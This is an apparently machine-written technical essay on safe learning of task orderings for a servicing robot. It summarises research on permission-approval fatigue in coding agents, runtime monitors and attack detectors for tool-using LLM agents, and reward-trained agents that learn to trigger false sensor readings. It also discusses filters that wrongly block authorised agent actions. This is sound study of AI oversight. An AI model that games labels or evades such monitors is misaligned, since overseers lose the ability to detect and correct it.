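In one case, a user could not download a file because of one pattern in a list of forbidden files. The server's log recorded only that permission was denied. Without knowing the cause, the administrator guessed at fixes and tried several other changes, some of which gave more users access to the server.

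Shen and colleagues then tested whether better messages would help. Their tool, SECLOG, finds the places in a server's source code where the program refuses access and adds details to the log, such as who was refused, what they were trying to do and to which file or table. They randomly divided 32 professionals into two groups of 16. Both groups worked on the same six problems, taken from real cases, with up to 30 minutes for each. One group saw the original log messages and the other saw SECLOG's.

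Shen and colleagues counted a fix as insecure if it gave the user or anyone else more access than the problem required. The table shows the results for the group with the original messages. A schema is a named group of tables and functions in a database.

| What the problem required | What the insecure fixes did | Insecure fixes (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to refer to one table | Granted all privileges on the table | 8 |
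| Permission to use a schema and add rows to one table | Granted all privileges on the table, the schema or both, or permission to add rows to every table | 8 |
| Permission to run certain functions | Gave access to every function in the schema, and once to every table too | 4 |
| A change of owner for one settings file | Removed users' individual settings, opened the file to everyone, or let every user log in | 6 |
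| A corrected pattern in a list of forbidden files | Let every user log in | 1 |
| A free network port | – | 0 |

That makes 27 insecure fixes in 96 attempts, or 28%. The group with SECLOG's messages made one insecure fix and finished every task, while the other group ran out of time on about a fifth of them.

In the first problem in the table, the original message said only that the server had denied permission. Some participants tried common privileges and, when these did not help, granted everything. Shen and colleagues later showed both versions of the messages to participants who had granted all privileges. After seeing the detailed version, these participants said they would have granted only what was needed.

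### What the operator learns from a refusal

How much an operator loosens the specification beyond what is needed therefore depends heavily on what they know about the refusal. SECLOG made the narrow fix easier to find, reducing participants' diagnosis time by an average of 64%, without changing which fixes were available or how hard they were to type.

A task automaton could report its refusals in similar detail, for example, "F refused as the first step; only P accepted here." If the robot had tried to open the live panel first, the message would have the same form, "O refused as the first step; only P accepted here." The tree doesn't record why P comes first, so the operator cannot learn from these messages that F is unrecorded and O is dangerous. Adding the missing information was easier with SECLOG because, in the five server programs that Shen and colleagues examined, the details missing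 from log messages were usually available in the same function of the source code. An automaton written from constraints could similarly include the reason for a refusal by naming the constraint that the step would break.

Even without reasons, software could show the operator what each repair would permit. *Multiview* describes a tool that does this for access control. It tries changes to the settings in a copy of the system, keeps those that let the blocked request through, and looks for the least permissive version of each. It then shows the administrator several options and what else each would allow. In a test with 20 participants and five real problems, the tool reduced insecure fixes from 44% to 2%.

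A tool could measure how permissive each repaired task automaton is by the set of orderings it accepts. Every repair in the servicing table accepts FPORL, so adding only that trace is the least permissive. The second and third repairs each accept an ordering the other rejects, so this measure can't rank them. The tool would have to show both and let the operator see that one accepts FOPRL. It could list the new orderings without identifying which are dangerous, provided the list was short enough to read.

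### Repeated requests from AI agents

Users of coding agents face a choice much like the operator's. By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". A user can approve one action without changing the rules, add a standing rule that allows a whole class of actions, or bypass the requests altogether, which is like switching the filter off.

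Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone says little about their care, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Their settings are better evidence of loosening:

- By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands.
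- 62% had either bypassed the requests at some point or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests bypassed.

Many of the standing rules permit far more than is needed to allow one blocked action. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules that are nearly as broad in practice, such as one that allows any Python command, at another 43%. Almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one if these are shares of all active users, but about half did if they are shares of rule-writers.

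Anthropic also tested how closely people read the requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, a request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The operator of the three-run tree could reach 50 requests after about 15 services.

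The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting automatic review as a replacement for manual approval.

Independent surveys also suggest that people approve requests hurriedly, though the evidence is self-reported. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 22% refuse to give blanket permission, and some interviewees who do give it still keep passwords or sensitive code off limits.

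In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for agent use. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types. An operator who knows the dangers of a live panel might therefore still approve requests without reading them.

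Operators can check fewer individual steps without supervising less overall. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic's usage data, that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped approving each step because they now watch the run as a whole. The servicing robot's operator could supervise this way only if they could stop the robot before it opened the panel.

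An experiment with people outside the software industry complicates the second premise. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. One group decided on every action. In a second, a model handled some of the decisions. The third first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

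People who could loosen the rules in advance mostly chose not to, setting 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and only ten to "allow". But when the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond the request, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Participants had individually approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead under standing rules. The comparison between the groups is imperfect because the group that set rules saw only the requests its own rules produced, and Yan assigned some late recruits to it without randomising.

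These results suggest that an operator can leave the specification strict and still let dangerous runs through by approving requests one at a time. The group with standing rules received about 11 requests instead of 18 and was no more careful with them. A more general automaton would interrupt the operator less often, but the operator might not read the remaining requests any more closely.

### Whether narrow repairs are enough

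None of these studies involved an automaton learned from recorded runs. Access rules govern who can do what, whereas a task automaton governs the order of steps. Databases have a command that grants all privileges at once, and a task automaton may have no such shortcut. An operator who knows the five-step job well would probably notice that FOPRL opens a live panel, but the same mistake would be harder to spot in a job with 50 steps. The studies show that people often loosen rules more than they need to when a broad fix is easy and the refusal is hard to understand, but they did not measure how often operators of task automata do this.

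A stronger objection is that adding one valid trace to a prefix tree is safe. If operators always repaired the tree this way, the third premise would be false. The servicing tree would need at most 12 such repairs to accept all 15 valid orderings, and it would never accept a dangerous one.

But the operator would have to check each trace before adding it. Someone who approves requests by habit could add OPFRL as easily as FPORL. The repair is also safe only for a raw tree. If the learner merges states by last label, adding FPORL lets the machine begin with F. The machine already allows O after F because of PFORL, so it now accepts FORL, a run in which the robot never cuts the power.

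Operators would also have to choose the narrow repair every time. The table shows the chance that at least one repair overshoots, assuming each repair independently has the same chance of overshooting as a fix in the SECLOG experiment. It compares a tree that needs 12 repairs with a more general automaton that leaves out only three valid orderings.

| Chance of overshooting per repair | 12 repairs | 3 repairs |
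|---|---|---|
| 27 in 96 (original messages) | 98% | 63% |
| 1 in 96 (SECLOG's messages) | 12% | 3% |

Real repairs would not be independent, and an overshoot can be much smaller than switching off the filter. In this example, though, better messages reduce the risk more than a more general automaton does, and using both reduces it most.

Organisations can also forbid broad repairs. In Claude Code, administrators can set the permission mode for everyone and block certain actions even if a user asks for them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a company whose engineers hated approving requests, but which considered skipping permissions too dangerous.

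Such a ban has to cover everything that has the same effect. Forbidding users to bypass all requests achieves little if they can still write a rule that allows any Python command, which is why Anthropic's automatic review ignores such rules. Similarly, an operator who is not allowed to switch off the servicing filter could let the robot do anything by giving the tree's root an accepting loop for every label.

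It would be safer to put "no O until P" in a second filter that the operator cannot edit. The robot could then never open a live panel, even with the tree switched off. But somebody has to know that rule and write it down. The second filter also would not prevent the stalls, so the robot still could not fetch the part first until somebody repaired the tree.

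## Cautious learners that still generalise

An engineer who knows the rule "no O until P" can write it into a separate filter for the servicing robot. A learner can also extract the rule from recorded runs if it stores the conditions that every run met instead of the runs themselves. These conditions can constrain the order of steps or the state of the world before each step. The learner rejects any sequence that breaks one of them, but accepts many sequences that nobody has recorded.

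### Keeping the constraints that always held

For each pair of steps, the learner checks whether one came before the other in every recorded run. If so, it keeps that order as a constraint. Otherwise, it allows either order. It then accepts any run that performs each step once and breaks none of the constraints.

Suppose the operator has recorded two services, POFRL and LFPOR. Of the ten pairs of steps, six occur in both orders: L with each of the other four steps, and F with P and O. The other four pairs give the constraints P before O, P before R, O before R and F before R. These are the true rules of the job, so the learner accepts all 15 valid orderings and none of the other 105, while a prefix tree built from the same two services accepts only those two.

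Two runs are enough here because they differ so much. From the three original recordings, the learner would keep coincidental constraints such as "P before F" and accept only four orderings, the three recorded ones and PFOLR, so the robot would still stall whenever it had to fetch the part first.

The learner never allows O before P, because P comes first in every valid run and no valid recording can remove that constraint. Further recordings remove only false constraints, so the learner can start too strict but cannot become too loose, as long as the valid orderings form a partial order and the recordings contain no errors.

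Jiang and Nicholls call the result the intersection order in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024). They study witness lists in twelfth-century legal documents, where bishops of higher status tend to come first. If a partial order allows N equally likely orderings, it produces any particular series of m valid runs with probability (1/N)^m. The intersection order best explains the observed runs because it has the smallest N of all the partial orders that allow them. As the number of runs grows, it converges on the true partial order.

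The intersection order is also the only most specific partial order that fits the recordings. Every other partial order that fits them, including the true one, accepts every ordering that the intersection order accepts. The intersection order therefore cannot accept an invalid run, whereas a most specific automaton with a limit on states can.

### How many recordings the constraints need

The learner rejects a new valid run only if the run reverses a pair of steps that had the same order in all earlier runs. Eight steps that can occur in any order form 28 pairs. For each pair, the chance that m random runs share one order and the next run reverses it is 1/2^m, so the expected missing mass is at most 28/2^m. Ten runs give an expected coverage of at least 97%, whereas the prefix tree needs about 120,800 runs to reach 95%.

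Learning the rules exactly takes only slightly longer. The chance that m runs all put a particular pair in the same order is 2/2^m. After 11 runs, the chance that any false constraint remains is at most 28/1,024, so the learner accepts all 40,320 orderings with probability above 97%.

The same method gives minimum figures for the servicing job, using the probabilities from the earlier coverage examples:

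| Job | Recorded runs | Expected coverage, prefix tree | Expected coverage, common constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing, equally likely orderings | 10 | 50% | at least 95% |
| Servicing, with habits | 20 | 84% | at least 94% |
| Eight steps in any order | 10 | 0.02% | at least 97% |

Habits slow this learner too. It keeps the false constraint "P before F" until somebody fetches the part before cutting the power, which happens in only one run out of 12 under the habits assumed here. If nobody ever does so, the learner never drops the constraint.

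An operator who chooses the runs deliberately needs fewer of them. *Bayesian inference for partial orders from random linear extensions* (2022) defines the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of complete orderings whose intersection gives that partial order. The dimension is two for the servicing job and also for eight free steps, where any ordering and its exact reverse are enough. But the operator has to know which steps are safe to move, because completely reversing POFRL would mean opening a live panel.

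The robotics paper *Learning Symbolic and Subsymbolic Temporal Task Constraints from Bimanual Human Demonstrations* (2024) also predicts that a learner will overestimate the constraints at first and relax them as some turn out to be coincidences. The test uses 216 computer-generated demonstrations of taking an electric motor apart. Each of 100 simulated learners receives 100 of these, one at a time and in its own order.

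### Rules that no partial order can express

Suppose a robot mops a corridor in three sections, a, b and c, and can leave by a door at either end. It can work in the order abc or cba, but any other order makes it cross a wet section. If each of these two orders is recorded once, no pair of sections has a fixed order across the recordings, so the learner accepts all six orderings, four of which are wrong. The prefix tree would accept only the two correct ones.

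In other jobs, this mistake could be dangerous. Suppose the servicing robot can make the panel safe to open (O) by cutting the power (P) or by pulling a fuse (K), and must have done both by the end of the job. POK and KOP are both safe, but after seeing both, the learner has no ordering constraints left, so it also accepts OPK, in which the robot opens a live panel. No partial order can express the true rule, "P or K before O", because neither P nor K has to come before O in every run.

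A recording error can also remove a true constraint. Suppose the operator has recorded all 15 valid orderings of the original job, and somebody then adds OPFRL by mistake. The prefix tree accepts only one dangerous ordering, OPFRL itself. The common-constraints learner drops "P before O" and accepts 30 orderings, 15 of which open a live panel.

*TaPeR* (Röfer, Stepanova and Valada, 2026) replaces the strict rule with an estimate of the probability that one step comes before another more than half the time. The strict rule, which the paper credits to Pardowitz and colleagues, enforces a precedence until a counterexample appears. If P comes before O in ten runs and after it in one, TaPeR's estimate is 99.7%, so a single error barely affects it. But ten runs with P before F and one valid run with F first also give 99.7%, so order alone cannot distinguish an error from a rare but valid ordering.

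TaPeR therefore also uses evidence about objects. Each step takes or releases control of an object, and TaPeR generally lowers the estimate for steps that share no object. On an existing benchmark and a new set of longer tasks, Röfer and colleagues report more accurate results from fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared. For the servicing robot, however, this evidence could be misleading, because the breaker and the panel are different objects, which would favour treating P and O as independent.

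Statistical models of ranked lists account for errors by modelling how they arise. The 2022 paper on partial orders allows individuals to "jump the queue", and Jiang and Nicholls allow small departures from a valid ordering in either direction. Both approaches treat the true order as uncertain, so they give up the guarantee that a constraint present in every valid run will be kept.

### Learning what each step needs

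The action models used to find harmless reorderings list each action's preconditions and effects, but people wrote them by hand. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) shows how to learn a cautious version from successful runs that record the full state before and after every action.

For the servicing job, the state could consist of five yes-or-no variables, one for whether each step has been done. The learner begins by treating everything true of the first recorded state before an action as a precondition. Each later recording of the same action removes the conditions that did not hold that time. What remains is the intersection of all the states in which somebody has carried out the action. The table shows the result for the two recordings POFRL and LFPOR:

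| Step | Preconditions after POFRL | Preconditions after both runs |
|---|---|---|
| P | No step done | P, O and R not done |
| O | P done; O, F, R and L not done | P done; O and R not done |
| F | P and O done; F, R and L not done | F and R not done |
| R | P, O and F done; R and L not done | P, O and F done; R not done |
| L | P, O, F and R done; L not done | L not done |

After the first run, the model allows only POFRL, and after both runs it allows exactly the 15 valid orderings. A few unnecessary preconditions remain, such as the one that prevents the robot from cutting the power after opening the panel, but they do not exclude any valid ordering.

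The learner lists a change as an effect only if it has observed that change. Stern and Juba prove that every plan made with the resulting model is sound, which means that it also works in the real world. The argument has three steps:

1. Every true precondition held each time somebody carried out the action successfully, so it is in the intersection. The learned preconditions are therefore at least as strict as the true ones.
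2. If the learner missed an effect, the variable must already have had its new value in every recorded case. That value is then a learned precondition, so the model allows the action only where the missing effect would change nothing.
3. Every action in a plan can therefore be carried out and has exactly the predicted result, so the plan reaches its goal.

This proof covers only what an action needs in order to work. A robot can physically open a live panel, so "power cut" may not be a true precondition of O. The learner keeps it anyway because the power was off in every recorded state before O. The protection therefore depends on the people who made the recordings always cutting the power before O. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) adds that a planner can enforce separate safety rules with a sound model, because the model's predictions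 hold in the real run.

Some solvable problems remain unsolved because the model omits any action that nobody has recorded, and may give recorded actions preconditions that are too strict. Stern and Juba use the example of a truck that drives from A to B, picks up a package, drives to C and unloads it. After this one run, the model allows the truck to drive from A to B only when the package is where it was during that drive, although driving does not depend on the package. A second run removes that condition.

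The choice of variables also affects how many orderings the model accepts. Suppose one variable records whether the robot is holding the new part, instead of whether it has ever fetched it. In both POFRL and LFPOR, the robot's hands are empty when it logs the job, so the learner treats empty hands as a precondition for logging and accepts only nine of the 15 valid orderings.

### A guarantee about the number of runs

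Stern and Juba assume that the recorded runs and new problems come from the same probability distribution, which can be of any kind. A problem consists of a starting state and a goal. With A actions, X variables and at most d values for each variable, it is enough to record

m ≥ (2 ln d · A / ε) · (X + log₂(2A/δ))

runs. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the learned model will then solve a new solvable problem with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

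Setting ε and δ to 0.05, five actions and five two-valued variables require about 1,753 runs. Eight actions and eight variables require about 3,621.

The proof divides the allowed failures into two kinds. A new run might use an action too rare to appear in the recordings, or it might use an action in a state that the learned preconditions exclude. For the second kind, there are at most d^(X·A) ways to assign preconditions to all the actions. An assignment that would block more than ε/2 of new runs has a probability of at most (1 − ε/2)^m of being consistent with all m recordings. The bound makes m large enough that these probabilities add up to at most δ/2.

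The proof also shows that the model allows the particular successful run paired with the new problem, not just some other solution, so the guarantee is comparable with coverage. However, the earlier figures of 44 runs for the five-step job and 120,800 for eight free steps are for an *expected* coverage of 95% when all orderings are equally likely. Stern and Juba's bound meets a stronger requirement, that 95% coverage is likely for any distribution.

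A prefix tree has to contain all 15 equally likely orderings of the servicing job for us to be 95% sure of 95% coverage, and 83 runs are enough for that. For eight free steps, this stronger requirement adds only about 1% to the 120,800 runs. On these figures, the tree has the better guarantee for five steps and a far worse one for eight. The bound for action models only roughly doubles between the two jobs because it depends on the number of actions and variables, not on the number of orderings.

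The bound gives a number of runs that is always enough, but a particular job may need far fewer. Two well-chosen runs were enough for the servicing job, although the bound was 1,753.

### Many objects and conditional effects

The original method learns separately about every combination of action and object, so experience with one truck doesn't help with another. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) describes a method that learns "lifted" actions, such as moving any truck between any two locations. In the paper's delivery example, which has two kinds of fact and three actions, 324 runs are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, however many trucks and packages there are.

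They also prove that no model that fits the recordings and is certain to be sound allows more than theirs. If a learner allowed more, its model might be unsound, and the recordings could not rule that out.

In tests on 12 standard planning domains, the method learned the real action model from one run in 11 domains and from two runs in the other. The recordings were simulated and had no errors, and a run often used the same action many times with different objects. A lifted precondition can refer only to the objects involved in the action, so the location of an unrelated package cannot become a condition for driving a truck. The servicing job has neither this repetition nor this restriction on preconditions, because each run contains each step once and the variables describe the whole job.

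The simpler version assumes that an action never uses the same object in two roles, because otherwise it may be impossible to tell from a recording which role produced an effect. An extended version keeps the guarantee in such cases, but preparing its model for a planner can take exponential time.

Learning side effects that occur only in some situations takes much more data. Mordoch and colleagues give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. Until the learner has observed a treatment in the relevant situation, it has to allow for an unseen reaction and refuse the treatment.

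Any learner with a soundness guarantee provably needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with n, the largest number of facts in a condition that triggers a side effect. One such learner has a matching upper bound for any fixed n. For five facts, five actions and ε = δ = 0.05, that bound is about 19,450 runs if n is 1 and 128,700 if n is 2. Someone has to specify n in advance, and if they set it too low, the learner may overlook a side effect.

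The experiments cover six planning domains, most with 100 problems each. The learned models solved every test problem in three domains, 25% in a fourth, 16% in a fifth and none in the sixth. In the fourth and fifth, the learned preconditions allowed at least 99% of the situations they should have, so excessive caution was not the main problem. The planner ran out of time or computing resources, probably because the learned conditions were complicated. In one of these domains, the share of solved problems fell with more recordings because the model gained an action that made planning harder.

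### When the recorded states are wrong or incomplete

The guarantee for action models depends on complete records of the state. If no variable shows whether the power is on, the model cannot distinguish a live panel from a dead one, just as a task automaton cannot without the corresponding label.

A false reading has a similar effect. If the sensor once reports that the power is on just before the robot opens the panel, the learner permanently removes "power cut" from the preconditions. Juba and colleagues expect that the method could tolerate random errors if they affect every fact equally or occur at known rates, but the model would then be sound only with high probability. They argue that no method can guarantee a sound model if actions also have random outcomes and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts. The learner could not distinguish a true precondition obscured by occasional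 sensor errors from a condition that usually holds by coincidence.

The method also assumes that an action needs all of its preconditions at once, so it cannot represent rules such as "P or K before O". If the breaker and the fuse are separate variables, the learner removes both conditions after seeing the runs POK and KOP, and its model then allows the robot to open a live panel. A single variable for whether electricity reaches the panel would avoid this, because it has the same value before O in both runs. Alternatively, the learner can consider either-or conditions of a limited size. Juba and colleagues show how to do this, but it requires more recordings.

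If new problems come from a different distribution, the bound on the number of runs no longer applies, so the robot may stall more often. But any plan it finds is still sound, provided the actions work as before.

### Pairing a sound model with a complete one

When a planner finds no solution with a sound model, the operator cannot tell whether the task is impossible or the model is too strict. Suppose 90% of problems are solvable and the planner solves 95% of those. It then fails on 10% of all problems because they are impossible and on another 4.5% because the model is too strict, so 31% of its failures are on solvable problems. To reduce that share to 5%, ε, the fraction of solvable problems it fails on, has to fall from 5% to about 0.6%, which raises the bound for the five-step job to about 15,000 runs.

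*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) handles this uncertainty with a second model. It keeps track of every action model that fits the recordings. The sound model allows only what all of these allow, as in Stern and Juba's method. The complete model allows whatever at least one of them allows. If the sound model provides a plan, the robot can carry it out. If even the complete model provides none, the task is impossible. In the remaining cases, the recordings do not show whether the task is possible, and the robot can ask the operator.

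The learner uses successful runs to make the sound model more permissive and failures to make the complete model stricter. Suppose the operator has the three original recordings and marks an attempt to begin with O as a failure. Of the learned preconditions for O, only "P done" did not hold at the start, so the learner can conclude that O requires P. The sound model also rejects F as the first step, but the complete model allows it. The robot could therefore report that O is known to be wrong as a first step and that F is only unrecorded there, a distinction a prefix tree cannot make.

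Aineto and Scala tested both models on four planning domains. They took successful actions from the solutions to 20 problems in each domain and generated failures by trying random actions along the way. They used half of these examples for learning and half for testing. The sound model never accepted a failure but rejected some valid actions, and the complete model did the reverse.

The comparison used F1 score, which combines the share of accepted actions that are valid with the share of valid actions that the model accepts. The complete model generally scored higher with few examples, but the sound model overtook it with more. The complete model's early lead doesn't make it safe to act on, because F1 score doesn't distinguish a harmless failure from opening a live panel. Collecting failures through random attempts would also be unacceptable for the servicing robot, since those attempts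 would include opening the panel with the power on.

Recorded failures can also reveal that the learner's assumptions are wrong. In the example with the fuse, POK and KOP rule out any precondition for O that involves the breaker or the fuse. If the operator also records that beginning with O is a failure, no set of preconditions fits all three examples. The learner can then report that either the recordings contain an error or the true rule has a form it cannot express. Without a recorded failure, it would get no such warning about preconditions, because a model with no preconditions fits any set of successes.

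## When refusing unseen orderings lowers risk

The main argument for a prefix tree, despite its stalls, is that an agent that repeats only recorded orderings is safer. In the servicing job this looks right, because the three-run tree accepts none of the 60 orderings that open a live panel. But the claim rests on several assumptions:

- The recorded runs were safe, and the recordings are accurate.
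- The labels capture everything that matters for safety.
- The agent works in circumstances like those of the recordings.
- Unfamiliar orderings lead to harm more often than familiar ones.
- Stopping partway is safe.
- Operators don't override the automaton when it refuses something.

If any of them fails, the tree may be no safer than a more general automaton.

### A recorded run that was unsafe

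Operators tend to choose recordings by their results. Suppose a technician services the machine by hand, opens the live panel without touching anything inside, and only then cuts the power. The trace is OPFRL, the machine works afterwards, and the operator records it as a success. The tree still rejects FPORL, which is safe, but now accepts a dangerous ordering, and adding more good recordings will never remove it.

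Agents that make tool calls raise the same problem. *AgentLTL* describes two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Given the same prompt, the agent reached the same correct answer through different sequences of calls. An operator who checked only the answers would record both runs, whether or not both followed a safe procedure.

Suppose OPFRL is the ordering in 1% of the runs the operator keeps. After 44 recordings, which give 95% coverage when the valid orderings are equally likely, the tree has a 36% chance of accepting OPFRL. After 83 recordings, the chance is 57%. Adding recordings therefore reduces stalls but also makes the tree more likely to accept a mistaken ordering.

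The operator could accept an ordering only after it has appeared twice. With 44 recordings, this would cut the chance of accepting OPFRL from 36% to about 7%, but also lower expected coverage from 95% to about 80%. Rare valid orderings, such as fetching the part first when the storeroom is about to close, would be the most likely to be refused.

### Errors that the machine memorises

A faulty sensor can have the same effect as an unsafe technician. If the signal for P arrives late, a safe service is logged as OPFRL, and the tree stores the error as a new branch.

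*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) studies how learners memorise noise in rewards. In one of its test worlds, an agent has to find equipment, mine gold or platinum, and carry the ore to a market. The payment varies with the ore's purity and the market price. An ordinary reward machine gives one fixed reward for each transition, so if two runs with the same labels earn 0.95 and 1.05, no such machine fits both.

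If the noisy runs all have different labels, a machine can fit them, but it needs extra states to reproduce accidental differences in reward. Corazza and colleagues write that such a machine "explodes in size, overfitting the noise". They tested the 2019 method for learning reward machines and policies together, which looks for the smallest machine that fits every reward exactly. In both of their noisy test worlds, it kept trying larger machines until it ran out of time.

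The paper's own method gives each transition a range of possible rewards. The user supplies a bound on the noise, and a run fits the machine if every reward lies within that bound of the transition's average. A solver then finds the smallest machine that fits the observed runs. The method provably converges to an optimal policy, as long as the noise is too small to hide the difference between rewards with different averages.

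Corazza and colleagues also tried replaying each surprising run several times and averaging the rewards. This worked in the mining world, though more slowly than their main method. In a second world, where the agent plants, waters, harvests and sells crops, the learner got stuck because the agent rarely repeated the same run. An operator who waits to see every ordering twice would have similar trouble with a long job. When Corazza and colleagues removed the noise, all three methods performed equally well.

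Their solution doesn't carry over directly to orderings. The learner can safely treat a reward of 0.97 as a reward of 1 because the two are close. But one swap can turn POFRL into either PFORL, which is harmless, or OPFRL, which opens a live panel. A learner that ignored every one-swap difference would accept both.

### A label without the step

Suppose the labelling function outputs P whenever the breaker's handle moves. The robot bumps the handle but doesn't turn it far enough to cut the power. It then opens the live panel and finishes the job. The trace is POFRL, the most familiar ordering. The prefix tree, the 14-state automaton and the rule "no O until P" all accept it.

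For a reinforcement-learning agent, this may be more than a rare accident, because its reward depends on the trace, not on the state of the wires. If bumping the handle takes fewer moves than turning it, training will favour the bump, and restricting the agent to recorded orderings does not discourage it.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* warns that errors in detecting events lead to incorrect machines. Its method calculates the probability of each event from the sensor's reading and known error rates. That helps when errors occur at random. But if the robot has learned a movement that reliably causes a false reading, the errors occur when they earn a reward, and the known error rates no longer apply. A voltage sensor at the panel would be a better remedy, because it measures the condition that makes O dangerous.

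Much of what matters in tool calls is the text that the agent sends and receives. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts safety rules by what a monitor needs to check them. Some need only the current call, while others need data from earlier in the trace or the time since an earlier event. This kind of monitor can't check rules about the meaning of free text. For example, "read file, send email" is the same sequence whether the email contains a timetable or a list of passwords.

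In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much the contents of tool-call traffic help detect attacks. The detectors were trained on 605 ordinary sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed what the agent sent to a tool, what it received, or both. One version used only metadata, chiefly the tools' names and the lengths of their responses, while the other used numerical summaries of the text.

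On tasks absent from the training data, a detector that used metadata had an AUROC of 0.64, and one that used contents had an AUROC of 0.917. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked session a higher score than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The attacks mostly didn't change which tools the agent chose, so a monitor that reads only tool names has little evidence for detecting them.

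Even the score of 0.64 may depend little on the order of the calls. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.675 on a different benchmark using only the length of the trace.

### A familiar ordering in changed surroundings

Suppose the factory fits the machine with a backup battery. Throwing the breaker no longer makes the panel safe, so all three recorded orderings now involve opening a live panel, but the tree still accepts them. A sound planning model would refuse O if one of its variables recorded whether the panel was live.

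Smaller changes can also matter, because somebody might switch the power back on while the robot is in the storeroom, between P and O. A rule with a time limit, such as "open the panel within two minutes of cutting the power", would reduce this risk but wouldn't help with the battery.

Zavrak's detectors show that testing a monitor under familiar conditions can overstate how well it works. When he let the same tasks appear in both training and testing, the score for metadata rose from 0.64 to 0.898. The detector had apparently learned which tools went with which task, which was of little use on new tasks.

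Cho and colleagues found that their automata could perfectly distinguish runs of one dataset from runs of another, but smaller changes were harder to detect. One automaton, built from four language models' runs on the same customer-service tasks, could replay every model's runs completely. The patterns that predicted failure still differed between models. A predictor trained on one model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.877 on that model and 0.786 on another. If an operator replaced an agent's model, the automaton might therefore accept every sequence even though the risk of failure had changed.

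When the surroundings stay the same, repeating recorded orderings has an advantage over using a general automaton, because the recordings can follow rules that nobody has written down. In the earlier example, a technician restores the power as soon as a log entry appears. If the people who made the recordings knew about him, they would always have logged the job last. A tree built from their runs would reject POFLR, but an engineer who didn't know about him would write an automaton that accepts it. The Minecraft-like world, where a fixed sequence did better than a partial order, is probably another example.

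### A stall with the panel open

If the tree refuses F as the first step, the machine is still closed and running, so the stall only wastes time. A stall halfway through can be dangerous. Suppose the robot is following POFRL and has cut the power and opened the panel when it finds the storeroom locked. After PO, the tree accepts only F, so the robot stops beside the open panel. The next person to restore the power will make the exposed parts live.

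The safe response is to close the panel. But nobody closed it early in any recorded run, so a tree used as a filter would also block that step if the step had a label. The automaton written from the constraints has the same gap, because the engineer was thinking about how to finish the job, not how to abandon it. In either case, someone has to add a safe way to stop.

*MENTOR* (2026) shows one way to state such a requirement for language-model agents. Its rules cover the order of tool calls and can include obligations the agent must meet before ending a run. The system turns the rules into a game between the agent and its environment, played on a finite graph. For the servicing robot, an obligation could be "once the panel is open, close it before stopping", and the environment could lock the storeroom. Solving the game would show which steps allow the robot to meet its obligations whatever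 the environment does. If closing the panel early were impossible, the robot would have to fetch the part before opening the panel, so PFORL would be safe and POFRL would not.

In software, a temporary block does much less damage than a permanent one. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested a defence that holds an agent's calls until it has completed checklist steps, such as obtaining explicit confirmation. The defence blocked at least one call in 307 of 1,242 episodes with no attack. It held 175 authorised calls before letting them through, and never let through another 147. Those 147 calls occurred in 101 episodes, 100 of which failed.

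Failures rose from 91 of the 1,242 episodes without the defence to 174 with it. A second defence blocked calls in only 32 ordinary episodes and never stopped an authorised call, so filtering doesn't have to cause wrongful stops. *TACT-Bench* counts only whether these episodes failed, but for a robot with its hands in a machine, the state in which it stops also matters.

### Comparing the expected losses

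A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how stalling trades off against harm. Suppose the tree stalls half of all valid runs and never allows harm, while a more general automaton never stalls but leads to harm in a share h of runs. A stall counts as 1 unit of loss and a harm as 100.

The tree's expected loss is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 per run, and the general automaton's is 100h, so refusing unseen orderings is better only if h is above 0.5%. If all of the harm occurs in the half of runs that the tree would have stalled, then more than 1% of those runs must end in harm for refusal to be better. That 1% is the loss from a stall divided by the loss from a harm. The operator should likewise refuse a single ordering if its chance of harm is higher than this ratio.

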